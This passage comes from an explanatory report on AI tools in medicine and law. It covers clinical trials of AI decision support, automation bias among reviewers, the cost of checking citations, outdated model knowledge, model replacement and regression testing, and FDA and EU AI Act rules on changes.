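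The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% in the main period. Penda used the same model throughout but also adjusted its instructions during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

An infant with low oxygen levels also died in the first month. The model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, but the software did not yet display such alerts reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

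A green result could also lead clinicians to stop looking for mistakes too soon. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green.

### Fewer errors on paper, no clear gain for patients

A randomised trial of almost the same tool followed within days in 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

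The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but cannot rule out a small one. Few patients in either group had a treatment failure, so even a real improvement in care would have been hard to detect. However, experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on alerts.

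### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

The Penda clinicians often rejected good advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for the opposite mistake, accepting bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six invented cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, and the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's suggestions.

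Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those participants, it lowered their reasoning scores by about 20 points on average.

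Both groups in the trial had access to AI, so the difference between them measures the effect of wrong advice compared with right advice. It does not measure the effect of exposure to AI, as Patel claims. All the physicians had taken the course, and 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them. But the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it, so it does not support Patel's conclusion that training does not solve the problem.

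Explanations may not protect doctors from a tool's errors either. *AI Consilium (2026)*, which summarises several physician trials, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### What makes an error easier to catch

Reviewers may do better when errors are easy to check. *Trusting the Tool (2026)* summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A false quotation is easy to check because a lawyer can search the judgment for the words. A misstated holding takes longer because the lawyer has to read enough of the judgment to understand what the court decided. People without a lawyer may not have access to the text, which is one reason Free Law Project offers free tools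 for opening court records.

Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but does not prevent it. In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, the AI estimate led them to correct 29 wrong judgements about whether the percentage was above a threshold, but also to abandon 38 right ones.

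The experts abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. Time pressure did appear to make the resulting errors larger. There were too few of these reversals for a formal statistical test.

Deciding first also protects only the decision, not the text the tool writes afterwards. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a 2025 case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer found relevant cases himself and then asked ChatGPT to highlight the favourable arguments in them. The result contained three invented cases and two misrepresented ones, according to the database. The lawyer needed to check the final draft as well.

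A reviewer who seldom finds errors also has less reason to keep looking for them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* reports a trial of an AI system for lung pathology in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, by the study's strict definition, a pathologist's result became worse because they adopted the AI's error. The pathologists therefore avoided this kind of harm in 90% of the cases where the AI was wrong. However, they knew they were in a trial, which may have made them more careful than usual.

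### Does checking cancel the time saved?

A lawyer who checks every citation can still save time by using AI, despite a common objection to review, if the checks are short. Suppose a tool saves four hours on a brief with 20 citations. The lawyer would break even at 12 minutes per citation. At two minutes each, enough to search for a quotation, the lawyer would still save 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, enough to read part of a judgment, the lawyer would lose an hour.

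But that calculation overstates the work that checking adds, because a lawyer writing without AI also has to read the cases. The objection is strongest when a tool cites many cases the lawyer would not otherwise have read, but the lawyer could delete some of those citations.

The medical trials provide little evidence that AI saves time, even before any extra checking. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. The median time per case was 519 seconds with it and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later trial described in *AI Consilium*, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.

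In the first Penda study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. The difference was larger in visits where the tool ran more often, so clinicians were probably using the time to respond to it. In the randomised trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Google's guardrailed AMIE saved physicians time, but it also conducted the patient interview for them.

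Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error would do. If checking a citation takes 10 minutes and has a 2% chance of exposing a serious error, the check is worthwhile when such an error would cause a loss equivalent to more than about 8 hours of work. Howe lost his fee for the whole appeal and faced possible discipline, so his loss was probably larger than that. If a better tool reduces the chance to 0.2%, the same check is worthwhile only when the loss would exceed 83 hours of work.

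### How a better model can weaken review

A reviewer who finds fewer errors may check less carefully. The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. For example, a false quotation from a real case is harder to notice than an invented case. The table starts from the 13 wrong answers in the hypothetical example of 100 legal questions.

| | Wrong answers from the tool | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong answers left |
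|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13 | 70% | 3.9 |
| Better model, equally careful reviewer | 5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| Better model, less careful reviewer | 5 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Much better model, no review | 2 | 0% | 2.0 |

With the better model, the whole system gets worse only if the reviewer catches less than 22% of the errors, and with the much better model, it improves even if nobody checks. None of the trials above compared the same reviewers working with better and worse models, so we don't know how much less carefully, if at all, reviewers check a better model's work. The fall in Charlotin's figures suggests that, for invented citations, improvements in the models have so far outweighed any loss of care.

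A good model can also outperform its reviewer. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources, but giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores. The trial used written cases with the facts already gathered, which are easier for a model than a real consultation. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than without it, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors and AI together did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

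As a tool improves, the reviewer has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that they might change by mistake. Review can then do more harm than good, as it can with automatic verifiers. A lawyer can reduce this risk by reading the source before changing an answer. A doctor often has no single source to check and must weigh the model's advice against the patient's account and the examination findings.

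A law firm or hospital could test its reviewers by planting errors in some practice drafts, as the automation-bias trial did, and leaving others correct. It could then count the errors reviewers caught and the correct answers they changed, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

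## What happens when the law, the medical evidence or the model changes?

A tool that passed its tests last year can become unreliable in two ways. The law or the medical evidence may change while the model keeps what it learned in training. Or the supplier may replace the model while the surrounding software stays tuned for the old one.

### A model keeps the medicine of its training date

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested the effect of outdated training data with 363 multiple-choice questions on points where a US guideline for treating COVID-19 changed between August 2021 and June 2023. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data extended past June 2023, scored over 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, whose data ended earlier, scored much lower. The newer models were also stronger in general, so the gap overstates the effect of the training date alone.

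Kim and colleagues cite a study by Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and James Zou of Stanford University in which models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. In an earlier paper, *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), the same researchers tested whether fine-tuning could update a model. They collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and chose 50 that each model did not yet follow. They fine-tuned the model on a question and answer about each change, then asked it the same question again and also described a patient whose treatment depended on the change.

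| Model | Repeats the new rule | Applies it to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |

One change raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 for adults with no other conditions. After training on the new rule, GPT-4o answered "75 years" when asked for the age directly. But when the researchers described a healthy woman of 72, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. The old rule had probably appeared in many forms in the original training data, and training on one new question and answer did not override them all.

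These models date from 2024, and the researchers used the suppliers' default training settings. Training on many documents about each change might work better, but it would take longer.

### Why replacing a document is quicker, and how it can still fail

With retrieval, a developer can correct the RSV advice by replacing one document. The system can use the new rule the next time someone asks about a 72-year-old, perhaps minutes after the update. Retraining requires new examples, a training run (the final one for Thomson cost nearly $450,000) and new tests of everything the model could already do.

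The quick repair fails if the old rule is still somewhere in the collection, for example in a hospital leaflet, and the search returns both versions. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on such a mixture by giving them an old recommendation together with evidence from the guideline that revised it, for 1,709 revisions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the revision, was clinically correct and included every clinically relevant part of the change.

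| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Many of the incomplete answers left out a detail, such as a condition on which patients should receive the treatment. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 300 answers, deliberately chosen to include many weak ones, and judged 61 of the sample's 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. MedGemma's medical training gave it no clear advantage over Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size.

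When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence, the share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share of fully updated answers hardly changed.

Wu, Wu and Zou note that a model may also answer from its training data instead of the passage. It may even accept both versions when they conflict. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with invented "outdated" ones that contradicted them. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90% of cases but rejected the outdated advice in only 39.5%.

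Retrieval made every model tested more likely to endorse the current advice, but it made two small models worse at rejecting the outdated advice. Llama-3-8B endorsed contradictory advice 45% of the time on its own and 70% of the time with retrieval. Preference training alone reduced the rate to 43%, and combining it with retrieval reduced the rate to 26%. This is some of the more direct evidence that the two approaches can work better together. However, the training and the document collection both seem to have covered the advice in the test, so the gain may be smaller for a guideline that appears after training.

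### Old law is sometimes the right law

Deleting the old version works for a clinical guideline but not for a statute, because a court may have to apply the law as it stood at an earlier date. In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court ruled on a woman's claim to her dead sister's old-age benefit. She lost because the law then in force did not count siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. When given the case with the amended text, a model answered that she could claim the money, but with the earlier text its answer matched the court's ruling.

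The example comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of 1,670 items drawn from Thai court decisions. For each item, the researchers stored both the law in force on the decision date and the law of September 2026. They tested 13 open-weight models, and three LLM judges marked the answers out of 10 under the Thai bar examiners' scheme. The table shows how many more points the models gained from the law in force on the decision date than from the September 2026 law.

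| Law cited by the court | Researchers supply the sections | Model searches for them |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amended since | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Repealed since | +0.79 | +0.47 |

Reading the wrong version of the law lowered the models' scores by 0.45 points when an amendment had changed the rule that decided the question, but did not lower them when it had changed only the wording. The models cited almost the same sections whichever version they read, so a verifier that only looked up section numbers would miss most of these errors.

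In the search test, the software filtered the results by date, so the model never had to choose between versions of the law. This fix changes only the system around the model, and its success depended on how well the search worked. The search found the sections the court had relied on 48% of the time with the filter, up from 40% without it. Models that rarely used the search tool gained nothing from the filter.

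Lawyers more often make the opposite mistake, applying an old rule to a new case, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not measure its effects. Both mistakes should be common in any tool that ignores dates, because just over half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite legislation that has since been amended or repealed.

### What a new model does to an old system

Suppliers retire their models roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), and every product built on a retired model then has to switch to another. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that in open-source applications, four in five switches came after the old model was no longer available.

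A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites an early example in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions.

*MDIA* reports that developers at the company TietAI replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in the part of their clinical system that reasons about the patient. The system's score on HealthBench Professional fell by 1.65 points, which was within the margin of error. The developers also found that their test had passed only the user's last message to the system, although 115 of the 525 cases contained follow-up questions. When they included the whole conversation, the system scored higher with the newer model because it handled follow-up questions better.

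Google offered the new model only through a global service, while the rest of the system ran in Europe. A hospital that had to keep patient data in Europe might not have been able to switch to it.

General chatbots show similar shifts on medical questions. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers to the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to the guidelines and others took it further away. With so few scenarios, ordinary variation between answers may explain some of these changes.

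Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked each of three OpenAI models 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times to separate real changes from chance. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the model's success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
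|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably worse on some questions, even where its average score rose. None of the tests was specific to law or medicine. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time, so accuracy on everyday questions would probably change less.

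The last row matters most for the software around a model. When the graders ignored superficial differences in format, the fall of 3.9 points shrank to 0.04. A human reader might not notice such differences, but a program that expects a fixed format could reject the answer. After fine-tuning, the fixed checks that Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran built for clinical answers blocked many answers because they were not in the expected format.

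Replacing the other components causes the same problem. *RAGFlip* (2026) found that a new search program loses some passages that the old one found. In a test on general knowledge, 15% to 21% of those losses turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rest did not, mostly because the model had already been getting those questions wrong. A new LLM judge can also misjudge search results that its predecessor judged correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) put the rate of such errors at only 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, with one set of instructions.

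### Running the same cases again

Regression testing means running a fixed set of cases before and after a change and looking for answers that got worse. Suppose a law firm's tool answers 170 of 200 test questions correctly with the old model and 174 with the new one. The new model may have corrected 14 answers but gotten 10 wrong that the old model got right. If those 10 include missed filing deadlines, the firm may prefer to wait before switching.

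One run per question is not enough, because a model's answers vary between runs. If both models answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a single run of each will show a right answer followed by a wrong one in 9% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.1). Among 200 such questions, about 18 would seem to have got worse although nothing had changed. Rerunning only those 18 would remove most of the false alarms, but it would not find real losses that the first run missed. In an earlier study that Xu and Wu cite, single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

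*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure for moving to a new model:

1. Run a set of test tasks on the new model and find the failures.
2. Rewrite the instructions for the failed tasks, using a guide to the new model.
3. Repeat until all the tasks pass.
4. Run the regression tests on the product's current workload, and add any new failures to the set of test tasks.

Tursio, which developed the procedure, used it to cut migration time from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. The instructions may end up fitted to the test cases, so a firm should keep some cases aside until the end.

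Hospitals also need to test models when nobody has announced a change. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* compares this testing with the control samples that laboratories run to check their instruments. It proposes a fixed panel of questions to detect changes in how a model communicates with patients, including how it describes risks and when it tells them to seek help.

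Benchmarks also become outdated when the law changes. The predecessor of *NitiBench+* used the text of Thai statutes from 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were out of date. A model that had learned the new law would lose marks on those questions for correct answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks and found none that graded whether an answer used the right version of the law.

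### Owning a model or renting one

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes. It can test a new version for as long as it likes and return to the old one. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests this as a remedy for unannounced updates, after finding that Claude 3.5's scores differed between its July and October 2024 releases. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends keeping the version fixed and testing again before any upgrade, because newer models did better on average but not on every measure or in every case.

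Owning a model does not keep its knowledge current. As the law changes, a frozen model depends more on retrieval every year. Further training may not solve the problem either. In *NitiBench+*, OpenThai 2.0 27B, a Thai version of Qwen3.8 27B, scored 5.10 with the search tool, while the original scored 5.48.

Renting gives access to stronger models. With the same search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78 and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39. The newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 7.55, but the difference between the two Claude models is small, and each answered each question only once. Claude Fable 5.2 also cost far more than DeepSeek, at about $1.74 per answer compared with 2.4 cents.

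A customer can get some of the control that comes with owning a model by renting a fixed, dated version, where the supplier offers one, and switching to a newer one only after running its own tests. This works until the supplier retires the dated version. For most law firms, it seems a better use of money than training a model. Owning a model makes more sense for a hospital that cannot send its records outside, or for a large publisher.

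### What regulators require after a change

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software that legally counts as a medical device. Software that advises doctors can fall outside that definition if, among other conditions, the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If software does count as a device, a significant change to it normally requires a new submission to the FDA.

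Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes that the FDA has approved in advance, which the manufacturer can make without a new submission. To get this approval, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the product. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan describes each intended change, explains how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks.

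The guidance calls for specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A company that owns its model can describe a planned round of retraining quite precisely, but one that rents its model cannot describe a replacement its supplier has not yet announced. It could specify the tests that any replacement must pass, though a general intention to adopt the supplier's next model would probably not qualify.

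The European Union's AI Act divides the duties between companies that make general-purpose models and companies that build on them. Since August 2025, model makers have had to document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties don't require model makers to show that their models answer medical or legal questions correctly.

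Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the whole system is accurate and robust enough for its intended purpose and that people can oversee it. A medical AI product is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to such products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

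Under the Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Replacing a rented model could easily qualify, even if the supplier describes the new model as an improvement.

A company that trains a general-purpose model further for a specific domain can also take on the legal duties of a model maker. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at about a third of the computing used to train the original model, and most fine-tuning for law or medicine uses far less.

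Both sets of rules therefore mainly require evidence about the finished medical product and its intended use. Legal research tools face much less regulation. The FDA does not regulate them, and the EU's high-risk category covers tools that help courts research and interpret the law, but not ordinary research tools for law firms. A firm whose vendor changes the model usually has to rely on the vendor's tests or run its own.
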